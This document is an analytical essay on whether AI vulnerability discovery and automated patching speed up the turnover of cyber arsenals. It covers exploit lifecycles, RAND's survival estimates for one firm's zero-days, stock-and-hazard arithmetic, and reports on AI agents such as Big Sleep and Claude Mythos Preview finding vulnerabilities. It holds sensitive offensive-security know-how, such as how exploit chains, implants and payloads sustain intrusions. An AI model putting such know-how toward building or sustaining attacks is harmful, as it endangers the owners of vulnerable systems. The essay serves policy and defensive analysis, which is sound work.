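# Does AI bug finding and automated patching speed up the turnover of cyber arsenals?

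## What is in a cyber arsenal, and why does it decay?

A cyber arsenal is everything that a state, a company or a criminal group can use at a given time to break into other people's computers and act inside them. The best-known items are exploits, which are working code, or sometimes only a procedure, for taking advantage of a flaw in software. Intelligence agencies, ransomware gangs and the firms that sell to them all keep stocks of exploits. These stocks shrink unless their holders keep finding or buying new exploits, because software makers find and repair flaws, and an exploit for a repaired flaw works only against people who have not installed the repair. AI systems have begun to both find and repair flaws, so they could increase these stocks or reduce them.

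### One flaw, from the first line of code to the last machine

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. Hall (2017), in the US Naval Postgraduate School thesis *Time Sensitivity in Cyberweapon Reusability*, cites an estimate of 20 flaws per thousand lines of code, only some of which an intruder can use.

Suppose a company called Tarn sells a program that hospitals and law firms use to send large files. In 2018 one of its programmers writes a routine that reads the length of a file name from the incoming message and uses it without checking it. A sender who gives a false length can overwrite part of the server's memory and make the server run their own commands. Nobody notices this vulnerability for two years, so it is not yet in anyone's arsenal.

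In 2020 an analyst at an intelligence agency spots the mistake. She has found a vulnerability but doesn't yet have an exploit. She can easily crash the server, but it takes her another three weeks to make it run her commands. Her code then has only the few privileges of the file program, so she needs a second exploit, for a flaw in the operating system, to get an administrator's rights. Together the two form an exploit chain, in which they have to work in sequence. Fixing either flaw breaks the chain, but she can combine the other exploit with a new one.

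Until Tarn releases a fix, its flaw is a zero-day. This follows the definition in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), from the US research institute RAND, under which a flaw stops being a zero-day when a fix is publicly released. Max Smeets's *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022) instead ends the zero-day period when the maker learns of the flaw, and calls a flaw that the maker knows about but has not fixed an "unpatched N-day". RAND's definition is more useful for thinking about how arsenals age, because a maker's knowledge of a flaw doesn't protect any system until the maker releases a fix.

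In early 2022 an administrator at a law firm sees the server sending data at four in the morning and passes the logs to Tarn. Tarn's engineers work out which flaw the intruder used, write a fix, called a patch, test that it breaks nothing else and release it in June. The flaw also gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record, an entry in the public list of disclosed vulnerabilities. It is now an n-day, a publicly known flaw that has a patch but can still be exploited on every machine whose owner has not installed it. Installing the patch is a separate step called deployment. Half of Tarn's customers update within a week. A hospital with one overworked technician updates in the autumn of 2023, and a forgotten server in a warehouse office runs the old version until 2026.

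The agency's exploit stopped being a zero-day in June 2022, and over the next four years it became useless against one customer after another.

*Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons* (Hall and Rowe, 2018) describes a flaw in Microsoft Word that a researcher found in July 2016 and reported to Microsoft in October. Attacks began in January 2017, when no patch was available. In April the security company McAfee also found the flaw, told Microsoft and published the next day. Two days later an exploit was for sale on the black market. Microsoft released its fix later that month, about nine months after the first discovery. It said the fix had taken so long because it wanted to find similar methods of attack and block those too. That is a reasonable explanation, and it means that a patch can make unreported exploits in an arsenal useless if the vendor takes the time to look for related attacks.

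### The other parts of an arsenal

An attacker needs more than exploits. Smeets, a researcher on cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, divides a state's offensive capability into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation. Hall and Rowe divide a single weapon into its means of delivery, exploit and payload. To explain decay, this section distinguishes five parts of an arsenal: exploits, implants and other access already in place, payloads, attack infrastructure, and skilled people. A patch is aimed at exploits and affects the other four mostly indirectly.

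An implant is software that an intruder leaves on a machine to return without breaking in again. Patching the hole the implant came through does not remove the implant. Hall and Rowe describe some implants that hide in the Windows registry, which the system loads at every restart, and others, called rootkits, that hide by intercepting the operating system's queries about files. The law firm in the example could install Tarn's patch on the first morning and still have the agency in its network. But if someone then found and removed the implant, the agency could not get back in through the same hole. Stolen passwords also give an intruder access, and patching does not invalidate them.

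The payload is the code that carries out the attack once the attacker is inside, for example by copying files, encrypting them or opening circuit breakers. An attacker can usually deliver the same payload with another exploit. Payloads usually become less effective because antivirus companies learn to recognise them by characteristic strings of bytes, but patches can sometimes weaken them too. When the Russian group Sandworm cut power in Ukraine in December 2016, its malware used a known vulnerability in Siemens protective relays, as Smeets recounts, so patching the relays would have disabled part of the payload.

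Attackers use two kinds of infrastructure, control and preparatory, and patches affect neither. Smeets says that after a failed operation, attackers generally discard the control infrastructure, which consists of phishing domains and the servers that send commands to infected machines. He says they rarely discard preparatory infrastructure, such as target databases and the ranges where they rehearse. Fancy Bear, a group based in Russia, spent more than $95,000 on control infrastructure to target people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

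Patches don't affect the people either, whom Smeets considers the most important element. He includes linguists, lawyers and target analysts as well as bug hunters. An agency that keeps its staff can rebuild its stock of exploits even after losing all of it, but the stock runs down if the agency loses the staff.

Attackers don't always need the software exploits that patching can remove. In *Exploits Were Never the Point* (2026), Volodymyr Styran, who writes as arunninghacker, and his co-author Denys Yashchuk reviewed 46 incident reports on Russian operations from CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team. In 35% of the operations the attackers used no software exploit, and in none did they use one to stay inside the network. Styran concludes that Smeets was wrong to put exploits in their own category, since they are one of several ways to get access. The figures come from one war,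 and incident reports can only record the exploits that investigators recognised, so they would miss a good zero-day. Still, it is hard to dispute that attackers rely on more than exploits. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2026) likewise argues that even if everyone disclosed every vulnerability, attackers could still trick employees, abuse badly configured systems and compromise suppliers. Faster turnover of exploits would therefore affect only one part of an arsenal, though it is the easiest part to count.

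### How an exploit dies

Tarn's exploit stopped working because the agency used it and somebody noticed. This is the familiar way to lose an exploit, but it is slower than it sounds. Hall and Rowe list the steps involved. The victim has to realise that there has been an attack. Someone has to find the flaw behind it, often by taking apart malware built to erase its own traces. The software's maker has to write a patch and test it, since a careless patch can break other systems or introduce new vulnerabilities. Users then have to install it, and until they do, an attacker can keep using the exploit against the same victim or others.

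An exploit can also stop working even if its holder has never used it. The product's maker may find the flaw in its own testing, or an outsider may find and report it, such as a researcher, a penetration tester hired by a customer, or a rival agency that wants it fixed. Independent discovery of a flaw that someone already holds is called a collision. Holders have no good defence against collisions because they do not know who else is looking.

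Buying exploits adds a similar risk. Smeets explains, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Risks of Managing a Purchased Cyber Arsenal*, that a broker may sell one exploit to several clients, sometimes after promising not to. If one client then uses it carelessly and it is discovered, it may stop working for all of them. Purchased exploits can be a significant part of an arsenal. The CIA files that WikiLeaks published as Vault 7 include fourteen exploits for Apple's iOS, four of which the agency had purchased.

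An exploit can also stop working without anyone intending it. A programmer at Tarn rewrites the file-name routine to make it faster, and the next scheduled update removes the flaw without anyone at Tarn having known it was there. There is no report or CVE record, and the agency may find out only when the exploit fails. The target may also replace its software. If the law firm moves to a competitor's product, the exploit still works elsewhere but is useless against the one network the agency cared about.

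*Incorporating Perishability and Obsolescence into Cyberweapon Scheduling* (Lidestri, 2022) calls the two groups of causes obsolescence and perishability. Obsolescence is the risk that someone patches the vulnerability before the holder has used the weapon, and perishability is the weapon's short life after first use. Hall also ties perishability to first use, but a year later Hall and Rowe applied the word to weapons that lose their effect even without use. The distinction matters because AI could affect the two separately. Tools that help software makers search their own code raise the risk of obsolescence, while tools that help victims notice intruders shorten a weapon's life after first use.

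The owner of an arsenal therefore has to keep paying for it. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues at RAND, estimates that maintaining at least five working cyberweapons would cost the US Marine Corps between $125 million and $375 million over five years. The range is wide because it is uncertain how complex the weapons would be and how long the vulnerabilities would last.

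### Smeets on transitory weapons

*A Matter of Time* (Smeets, 2018) gives the standard account of this decay. It calls cyberweapons transitory, meaning that their ability to cause harm is temporary, and argues that they differ from other weapons in this respect in kind as well as in degree. The difference in degree is easy to grant. A difference in kind is at least plausible, because someone who has never heard of a cyberweapon can disable it by fixing a bug in the software it exploits, such as a file-transfer program, and missiles don't fail that way.

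His life cycle extends an older idea of the security writer Bruce Schneier, the "window of exposure". As Hall sets it out, it has six dates:

- the vulnerability enters the code;
- someone discovers it;
- someone exploits it;
- the maker becomes aware of it;
- the public learns of it;
- the maker releases a patch.

The order can vary. In the Word case, Microsoft knew of the flaw months before the attacks began. The window of exposure runs from the first date to the last, which in the Tarn example is 2018 to June 2022.

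That window has the wrong start and end dates for the holder of an exploit. The agency could not use the flaw before 2020, and it could still get into the warehouse office in 2025. Tierney and colleagues add full adoption of the patch to the timeline, and note that analysts typically don't know when that happens or when the flaw entered the code. Anyone measuring the life of an arsenal from public records therefore has good dates for the middle of the timeline but poor ones for its beginning and end.

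In *Quantifying the Milestones of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, Lidestri and Rowe (2022) draw on Smeets to describe an exploit's life in terms of delays, which fits the attacker's position better. The awareness delay is the time before the maker learns of the flaw, the patching delay is the time it then takes to produce a fix, and the adaptation delay is the time users take to protect themselves. An exploit in use lasts roughly as long as the three delays combined. If AI cuts the patching delay from a month to a day and the hospital's technician is as busy as before, the exploit works there for about a month less, but the other two delays don't change.

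Some weapons last much longer than others. In six propositions, Smeets attributes the differences to three technical features (the type of vulnerability, the kind of access and the payload) and to the characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

The payload most clearly affects how soon after first use the maker learns of the vulnerability. A payload that brings down a whole system is quickly noticed, while one that quietly copies documents may go unnoticed for much longer. In Hall's account of the argument, the number of targets also matters. The more targets an attacker hits, the sooner somebody notices, though a large pool of targets will also contain more people who never install the patch.

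Other work supports the rest of the list. Tierney and colleagues found that makers of mobile phone software issue minor updates every 20 days on average, while makers of industrial control systems issue them every 178 days. Phone software makers therefore have far more chances to remove a vulnerability, knowingly or not. Hall and Rowe note that malware that gains access through the hardware supply chain is hard to find, but also hard to install and hard to replace after discovery.

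How long an exploit lasts depends heavily on how sparingly the attacker uses it. The US National Security Agency built a tool called FOXACID, known from the Snowden leaks, which matches exploits to targets. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, it reserves the most valuable exploits for the most important targets and uses less valuable ones on technically sophisticated targets, where the chance of detection is high. An exploit's lifespan also depends on defenders, who differ in whether they notice an intrusion and how soon they update.

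An arsenal therefore has no single rate of decay. Two agencies with the same number of exploits can lose them at very different speeds if one uses phone exploits freely and the other keeps exploits for power-station controllers in reserve. Smeets also argues that decay favours great powers because they can better afford replacements.

### What AI could change

The size of a stock of exploits depends on how fast new usable exploits are added (replenishment) and how fast existing ones stop working (depletion). The turnover rate is the share of the stock that stops working and has to be replaced each year.

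If AI only increases the supply of new exploits, the stock grows, but each exploit lasts as long as before, so the turnover rate does not rise. If AI only makes exploits stop working sooner, the stock shrinks and its holder has to work harder to keep what is left. If it does both, the stock could stay the same size for years while its contents change several times over, and a yearly count would not show the turnover. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because a tool that finds a bug for an attacker may find the same bug for the software's maker.

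The question is therefore how much AI has sped up each flow, and for which kinds of exploit. Counts of bugs found and fixed are not enough to answer this, because fixing a bug weakens an arsenal only if someone held a working exploit for it, and only on machines that have the patch.

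## How fast did arsenals turn over before AI, and how is turnover calculated?

To tell whether AI has sped up the turnover of cyber arsenals, we need to know how fast they turned over before it. The evidence is thin because holders of exploits keep their losses secret. The best evidence comes from a 2017 RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, who obtained records of exploits that a private firm had collected from 2002 onwards.

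### One firm's exploits

Ablon and Bogart call the firm BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and governments use many of its products, so RAND treats its stock as a rough stand-in for the arsenal of a capable state. The records covered 207 exploits against software from 64 vendors, most often Microsoft (55) and Linux (39). The data omit another 20 to 30 exploits because they were too sensitive. Most of those presumably still worked, so omitting them probably makes BUSBY's exploits look a little shorter-lived than they were.

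Three analysts spent a week going through the firm's code and notes, looking for three dates for each exploit. An exploit's "birth" is the day a researcher found the vulnerability and judged it worth exploiting. It is "mature" when it works reliably, and it "dies" when an outsider publicly discloses the vulnerability. To find deaths, the analysts searched vulnerability databases, mailing lists and the open web, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each flaw. They counted an exploit as dead even if someone had only mentioned the flaw on a mailing list as an ordinary bug, without realizing it was a security problem.

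By March 2016, outsiders had disclosed the vulnerabilities behind 75 of the 207 exploits. Another 66 were still secret and worked against products that their makers maintained. Thirteen were "immortal", meaning the maker had abandoned the product and would never patch it. BUSBY had disclosed eight itself. Programmers had unknowingly removed the vulnerabilities behind 21 when they rewrote the surrounding code, and the analysts could not determine the status of the remaining 24.

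To estimate lifetimes, RAND used the 127 exploits that had a known birth date and were clearly either secret or disclosed. Of these, 63 had died and 64 had not. An exploit born in 2014 and still secret in 2016 had lived for about two years, but nobody knew how much longer it would last. Excluding such exploits, or treating 2016 as their date of death, would make lifetimes look too short. RAND therefore used the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For each age at which an exploit died, the method calculates the share of exploits still under observation that survived past that age. Multiplying the shares up to any given age gives the chance of surviving past it.

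On this estimate, a quarter of the exploits were dead by 1.51 years, half by 5.07 years and three quarters by 9.53 years. The last figure is less reliable than the other two, though people often treat it as equally reliable. Only three exploits in the sample had been under observation for nine years, and the survival curve fell below a quarter when one of them died.

The Kaplan-Meier curve never reaches zero because so many exploits were still alive, so it cannot give a mean life. To get one, RAND fitted an exponential curve, which assumes that an exploit's chance of death per unit of time, called the hazard rate, is the same at every age. The rate can be reproduced from RAND's table of deaths by age, which totals 63 deaths in about 434 exploit-years of observation (one exploit-year is one exploit watched for one year). Dividing 63 by 434 gives a hazard rate of 0.145 a year, and the mean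 life is 1 divided by 0.145, or 6.9 years. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 5.4 to 8.8 years, because there were so few deaths.

RAND found no statistically significant difference in how long exploits lasted by type of flaw, operating system, open or closed source code, or class of exploit. Class of exploit came closest to significance. Exploits that work remotely had an estimated mean life of 5.1 years, against 7.6 years for those that require existing access to the machine. When RAND grouped remote exploits with those that attack a user's own programs and compared them with all others, the difference just missed significance (p = 0.068). If it is real, attackers lose the exploits they use to break in faster than those they use once inside.

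In the same records, the median time to build a replacement, from finding a vulnerability to having a working exploit, was 22 days. BUSBY finished 71% of its exploits within a month, though one took 955 days. These times exclude the search for the vulnerability, which researchers told RAND generally takes longer. Some of the longer times also include pauses, since an analyst might put an awkward exploit aside for months until a customer wanted it.

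### Two yearly rates from the same records

RAND also estimates that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days within a year, which doesn't match the mean life. A constant hazard of 0.145 means that 13.5% of exploits are lost within a year (1 − e^−0.145), while a loss of 5.7% a year would give a mean life of about 17 years.

The two numbers come from different calculations. RAND's presentation of the study explains the 5.7%. The firm adds new exploits to its stock during an interval, say 365 days. At the end, the exploits whose vulnerabilities have become public are counted as a share of the stock and then removed. The 5.7% is the median of these shares across every interval from 2002 to 2016.

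This gives a lower figure for several reasons. The calculation used 192 exploits, including those for abandoned products, those that code rewrites had removed and those of unknown status. The last two groups made up nearly 30% of the stock in a typical year, and by definition they could never count as found by someone else. The survival estimate leaves those two groups out. Exploits that BUSBY acquired late in a year also had only a few weeks to die before the count.

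The median can also be well below the average when losses are uneven. If a firm loses 2%, 4%, 6%, 20% and 30% of its stock in five successive years, the median loss is 6% but the average is over 12%. BUSBY's losses were uneven in this way, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, larger than the annual median of 5.7%. The median depends heavily on the interval. It is 0.87% for 90-day intervals, which over four quarters would come to about 3.4%, well short of the annual figure. For 30-day intervals it is zero, because in most months nobody disclosed anything. Over the whole 14 years the overlap is 40%.

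So the 5.7% figure is what someone would typically find when checking a mixed stockpile of exploits at the end of the year, but it is a poor guide to how many replacements the stockpile needs. The hazard is a better guide, although it leaves out code rewrites. RAND did not count these as deaths in its survival estimate, but an exploit that fails against the current version of a program is at least partly lost to its holder. Adding the 21 rewrites to the 75 public disclosures raises the number of deaths by more than a quarter, which would reduce the mean life to between five and six years. Researchers whom RAND interviewed believed that code changes killed most of their exploits and that rediscovery was less common. In BUSBY's records the proportions are reversed, perhaps because a public report is much easier to find afterwards than a silent rewrite.

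### Why public bug reports give higher figures

Researchers who can't see a secret stockpile have studied bugs that more than one person reported. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected 2,679 records of serious vulnerabilities in four pieces of software and found that 12.7% had at least two independent finders. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. It was 3.5% for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that figure is based on two duplicates among 57 records.

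These figures come from the October 2017 revision. In July, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged that many of the supposed duplicates in the Chrome records were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports by the same person. The corrections lowered the figures for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each. Herr and Schneier also withdrew a claim that their rates applied to the US National Security Agency's stock of vulnerabilities, because nobody outside the agency knows what those vulnerabilities are like.

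Herr and colleagues argue that RAND's collision rate is too low, especially for the first 90 days, but the two groups counted different things. Herr and colleagues used public bug trackers, which list only flaws that somebody has found and decided to report, so their sample favours flaws that people can find. Many hunters also search the same few popular programs, often with the same automated tools and for the same rewards, so they tend to find the same bugs. BUSBY's researchers were a small team looking for flaws they could turn into reliable exploits. RAND suggests that they may have found different flaws partly because manual analysis turns up different bugs from automated testing. Herr and colleagues also obtained figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for bug hunters. These fit RAND's explanation if the most severe bugs are also harder to find, which seems likely.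 Hunters rediscovered 16.9% of Bugcrowd's most severe bugs but more than a quarter of those in the next two tiers.

The studies also measure time differently. In a bug tracker, the period for counting duplicates starts with the first report and effectively ends when the maker publishes a patch, because few people report a bug that already has a fix. That period may last only weeks. For Chrome, the share of bugs with a second finder was 6.9% after one month and 9.5% after three. For Android, it was 13.9% and 20.2%. Herr and colleagues compare their totals with RAND's one-year rate, but their method can't follow a vulnerability that stays secret for a year, let alone seven. The 12.7% is therefore not a hazard, and it is close to the 13.5% implied by RAND's hazard only by coincidence.

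The bug-tracker method probably undercounts independent discoveries of the same bug within its short window. In 2014, a Google engineer and a Finnish security firm independently found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only the engineer.

Neither study measures how often two intelligence agencies find the same flaw. Clary (2017) raises this about RAND's data in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, which discusses how the US government decides whether to keep a vulnerability or disclose it. He thinks public discovery may overstate the overlap between rival agencies, which could be searching very different software. This gap in the evidence is serious for a government worried about leaving its own citizens exposed, but it matters less for turnover, because public discovery is what usually leads to a patch. If a rival finds the flaw and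 also keeps it secret, both have a working exploit until somebody reveals it or the software changes.

### A seller's estimate of one year

Some people in the trade thought RAND's estimate of the average zero-day lifetime was far too high. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, the chief executive of Exodus Intelligence, which sold zero-days for both attack and defence, put the average at about one year, with a range of one month to three years.

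An average life of one year would mean a hazard of about 1 a year, seven times RAND's estimate. Part of the gap could arise if sellers mainly remember exploits that have died, since those still working have no final age. In BUSBY's records, the mean life is about 2.3 years instead of 6.9 if one counts only the 63 exploits that died and places each death in the middle of the year in which it occurred.

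The kind of exploit may explain some of the rest. BUSBY bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. Code rewrites removed two of them, and the other seven became public after just under a year and a half on average. Nine is a very small sample, but more people may well be looking for an exploit that has passed through a market, or for something close to it. Brown also said patching and disclosure had become much more common in the previous five years or so. If he was right, an average over 2002 to 2016 would overstate the life of an exploit in 2017.

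His maximum of three years is harder to accept. Half of BUSBY's exploits lasted about five years, and RAND mentions that Exodus changed its disclosure policy after finding zero-days that had gone undetected for four. The one-year figure could be right for exploits that people sell and use heavily, but it is probably too short for exploits that a careful holder finds and keeps in-house. One team told RAND that buyers were happy if an exploit lasted 12 months, and that the team itself preferred its exploits to stop working after about 18 months so that it could sell new ones.

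### From a lifetime to a turnover rate

With a lifetime in hand, the size and turnover of a stock follow from simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the inflow, meaning the number of new usable exploits that a holder adds each year, and *h* the hazard. If the holder has *S* exploits, it loses *hS* of them a year, so the stock changes at a rate of

*a* − *hS*.

When the stock is small, losses are smaller than the inflow, so the stock grows. Losses rise with it until they equal the inflow, and the stock then stays at *a/h*. The mean life of an exploit is 1/*h*, and the turnover rate is *h*.

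With RAND's mean life of 6.9 years, a holder of 100 exploits loses 14.5 a year and needs 14.5 new ones to keep its stock at 100. One firm, BUSBY, found about that many. RAND's yearly counts of its finds total 194 over 14 years, or roughly 14 a year, with a peak of 29 in 2010. If the holder stopped adding exploits, it would have about 86 left after one year and 48 after five.

These numbers are uncertain because exploit lifetimes are uncertain. At the ends of RAND's confidence interval, the holder needs 11 to 19 new exploits a year. With Brown's average lifetime of one year, it needs 100. Credible estimates of turnover before AI already differ by a factor of seven, so a claim that AI has doubled turnover would be hard to check.

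AI could change the inflow, the hazard or both. The table shows where the stock settles in three hypothetical cases.

| Case | New exploits a year | Hazard a year | Stock | Mean life | Turnover rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.5 | 0.145 | 100 | 6.9 years | 14.5% |
| Hazard triples | 14.5 | 0.435 | 33 | 2.3 years | 43.5% |
| Hazard and inflow both triple | 43.5 | 0.435 | 100 | 2.3 years | 43.5% |
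| Inflow rises tenfold | 145 | 0.145 | 1,000 | 6.9 years | 14.5% |

Suppose that AI helps only the people who find and fix bugs, and the hazard triples. The stock gradually falls to a third of its size, with about 77 exploits left after one year, 61 after two and 41 after five. The holder still produces new exploits at the same rate, so once the stock has settled, it loses as many each year as it did before, 14.5, but from a stock of 33.

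If the inflow triples as well, a declared total would stay at 100 while the holder lost and replaced 43.5 exploits a year. Of the original 100, about 65 would still work after one year and only 11 after five years, compared with 48 after five years in the baseline case. Operators would have to plan for exploits that might not work the next year, and developers would have to produce three times as many to keep the total at 100.

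If inflow alone rises tenfold, the stock grows towards 1,000 over many years, reaching about 220 after one year and 560 after five. Losses grow with it, from 14.5 exploits a year to 145, but the share lost each year stays at 14.5%. Anyone counting only dead exploits would eventually see ten times as many and might wrongly conclude that arsenals were turning over ten times as fast. Measuring turnover requires knowing how many exploits were in the stock as well as how many died.

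Few such numbers exist for real arsenals. According to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, the government did not say how many more it had found that year and kept. Healey (2016), a researcher at Columbia University, estimated that the government kept very few each year, probably in single digits, and held dozens in total. Adding five to nine a year, each with a life of 6.9 years, would eventually give a stock of about 35 to 62, so Healey's two estimates could be consistent if American exploits last about as long as BUSBY's. If they lasted one year, the stock would be no bigger than the number added each year.

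Healey's figures for earlier years fit less well. *The U.S. Government And Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Durusau, 2016) quotes a passage from the same paper, in which Healey estimates that the government kept dozens of zero-days a year before 2014 but says that its arsenal could hardly be much larger than 50 or 60. If the government added two dozen a year and lost them at RAND's hazard rate, the arsenal would grow to about 165, and two years of much lower inflow would not bring it below 100. Either the government lost exploits faster than BUSBY did, perhaps by using them, or one of the estimates is inaccurate.

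### Young exploits die faster

BUSBY's exploits died faster in their first year than a constant hazard predicts. Of the 127 in the survival estimate, 26 died in that first year, compared with about 17 under the exponential curve. Splitting RAND's table of deaths by age gives an annual hazard of about 0.23 in the first year and about 0.115 after it. RAND accepted a constant hazard because the confidence band around the changes was wide, which is reasonable with 63 deaths, but acknowledged that the exponential curve tended to overestimate survival in the first two years.

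A likely reason is that some flaws in any stock are easier to find than others. The easy ones are found early, so the older part of the stock consists increasingly of hard ones. An exploit that has lasted three years would then be more likely to survive the next year than one finished last week, although the simple model assigns both the same chance.

This objection does not change the long-run figures of 33, 100 and 1,000, provided the mean lives in the table are right. Once inflow and losses balance, the stock equals the inflow multiplied by the mean life, whatever the pattern of deaths (Little's law). The path towards those figures is less certain. A year after a tenfold rise in inflow, about 60% of the stock would be less than a year old. With BUSBY's higher first-year hazard, the turnover rate would then be nearer 19% than 14.5%, and would fall back only as the stock aged. A sudden increase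 in new exploits could therefore raise turnover for a while even if nobody had become better at finding and fixing bugs.

The hazard may also have changed between 2002 and 2016, but RAND's report is unclear about whether it rose or fell. Its summary says outsiders found vulnerabilities from after 2008 faster than earlier ones, while a later chapter says a number of exploits from 2008 onwards lasted longer. BUSBY's finds from 2010 did worse than those from any other year. RAND suggests new protections in software from 2011 may explain this.

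The records also don't distinguish exploits that customers used from those that went unused. None of the researchers RAND interviewed believed that a customer's operation had exposed one of their exploits, but customers don't tell them how they use the exploits. One development group estimated that half of its exploits were never used. The 0.145 is therefore an average over exploits with very different histories, and a holder who uses its exploits heavily should expect to lose them faster.

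### Chains break sooner

An exploit chain breaks when any one of its exploits stops working, so if the exploits fail independently, the chain's hazard is the sum of theirs. Five exploits with a hazard of 0.145 a year each give the chain a hazard of 0.725, which means an average life of 1/0.725, or about 1.4 years, and a 48% chance of lasting a year. A chain of two lasts about three and a half years on average. If every exploit's hazard tripled, the five-exploit chain would last about five and a half months on average.

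This assumes that the holder has no spares. RAND points out that the holder may be able to revive a broken exploit by replacing only the part that someone discovered, though a replacement can be trivial or very hard to find. If the holder starts with one spare for each of the five links, and the spares age at the same rate as the originals, the chain lasts about 3.5 years on average. Doubling the stock from five exploits to ten therefore adds about two years. A stock of 100 exploits can give lasting access to a difficult target or almost none, depending on whether the exploits can replace each other.

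BUSBY's data weakly suggest that chains stop working sooner. The seven exploits that either combined several types of flaw or fitted no main category had an estimated mean life of 3.9 years, but the confidence interval ran from 1.6 to 9.4. Some of BUSBY's exploits relied on more than one vulnerability, so the estimates of 6.9 years for a single link and 1.4 years for a chain of five are both slightly too short.

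The links in a real chain are rarely independent. Researchers told RAND that once somebody publishes a flaw in one part of a program, others search the same code and find more. A victim who catches a chain in use may also recover several of its exploits together. When exploits are lost together, a chain breaks less often than the calculation predicts for links of the same average life, but the holder has more to replace each time. Spares also help less, since a spare that exploits the same component may be lost to the same patch. The 3.5 years for a chain with spares is therefore close to a best case.

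## How much can AI add to a stock of exploits?

BUSBY's researchers added roughly 14 exploits a year to their stock. To beat that rate, an AI system has to find unreported flaws and then turn them, or help someone turn them, into exploits that work against machines worth attacking. There is plenty of public evidence that AI can find such flaws, since companies like to announce the bugs they find. There is less evidence that it can build, or help build, working exploits for those machines, and most of that evidence comes from a company that sells the models.

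### How a language model finds a bug

The systems that do this are agents, which are language models with access to tools such as a code browser and a debugger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The team puts a program and its source code on an isolated machine, starts an agent there and gives it a one-paragraph prompt to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be and runs the program to check. It revises its guess and tries again until it either reports that it found nothing or writes a bug report with an input that demonstrates the flaw. To keep hundreds of agents from finding the same bug, the team assigns each one a different file, starting with those that a model has rated most likely to contain flaws. Another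 agent then reads the reports and discards the trivial ones.

Fuzzing, the main automatic method before AI, does not require understanding the code. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. Better fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further. Fuzzing is cheap and has found a great many bugs, but reaching the faulty line is often not enough to make the program fail. In 2026, one of Anthropic's agents found a flaw dating from 2010 in FFmpeg, a library that handles video for much of the internet. Years of fuzzing had missed it because the program failed only under a condition that real video never comes close to meeting.

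Fuzzing also misses logic bugs, such as a login page that lets someone in without a password, because they don't cause a crash. Carlini and colleagues found many logic bugs with their agents, but say they can't confirm these reports nearly as reliably as reports of crashes.

### From one bug to thousands

Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, worked with Google DeepMind to build an AI agent called Big Sleep. In October 2024 the agent found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database engine that a great many programs use. Google Project Zero (2024) believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

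The researchers had made the task easier by giving the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asking it to look for related problems that the change might have left unfixed. The agent's first test failed because it needed an extension that was missing. The agent then switched to another component, much as a human researcher might, and eventually crashed the program through a flaw only loosely related to its first suspicion. The team then tried to find the same bug by fuzzing, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time. They still thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably do at least as well as their agent.

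SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before any official release contained it, so nobody could have stocked an exploit for it. Big Sleep's output has stayed small and selective, with 87 reports by October 2026 according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the published evidence by researchers at the US standards institute NIST and two universities. One of Big Sleep's later finds was a bug that attackers already held.

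The company XBOW has an agent that tests web applications. By June 2025 the agent had sent 1,060 reports through HackerOne, a platform where companies invite outsiders to report bugs. The companies had closed 886 of them by then and judged 72% of those, about 640, to be genuine. Few of these bugs would have been much use in an arsenal, because a flaw in one company's website gives access only to that company, and the company can remove it completely without waiting for customers to install anything.

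The largest numbers come from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the project's first weeks, partners searching their own software found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 400 of these. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities of all severities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures.

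The other set, from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, is easier to assess. It contains 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating.

From this, Anthropic projects that its open-source findings include nearly 3,900 serious vulnerabilities, or 62.4% of 6,202. The projection assumes that the unchecked findings will hold up as often as the checked ones. They may hold up less often, because Carlini and colleagues describe sending the most severe bugs to the human checkers first. In April, contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings for 89% of a sample of 198. By May, the checkers were upholding the high or critical rating for only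 69% of the findings that were real. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, but the larger May sample suggests that the model tends to overrate the severity of its findings.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier calls the data fishy and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of releasing details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic has a fair reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, and it has published cryptographic fingerprints of some unreleased exploits so that it can later prove it had them. But outsiders can't use those fingerprints to check the totals now.

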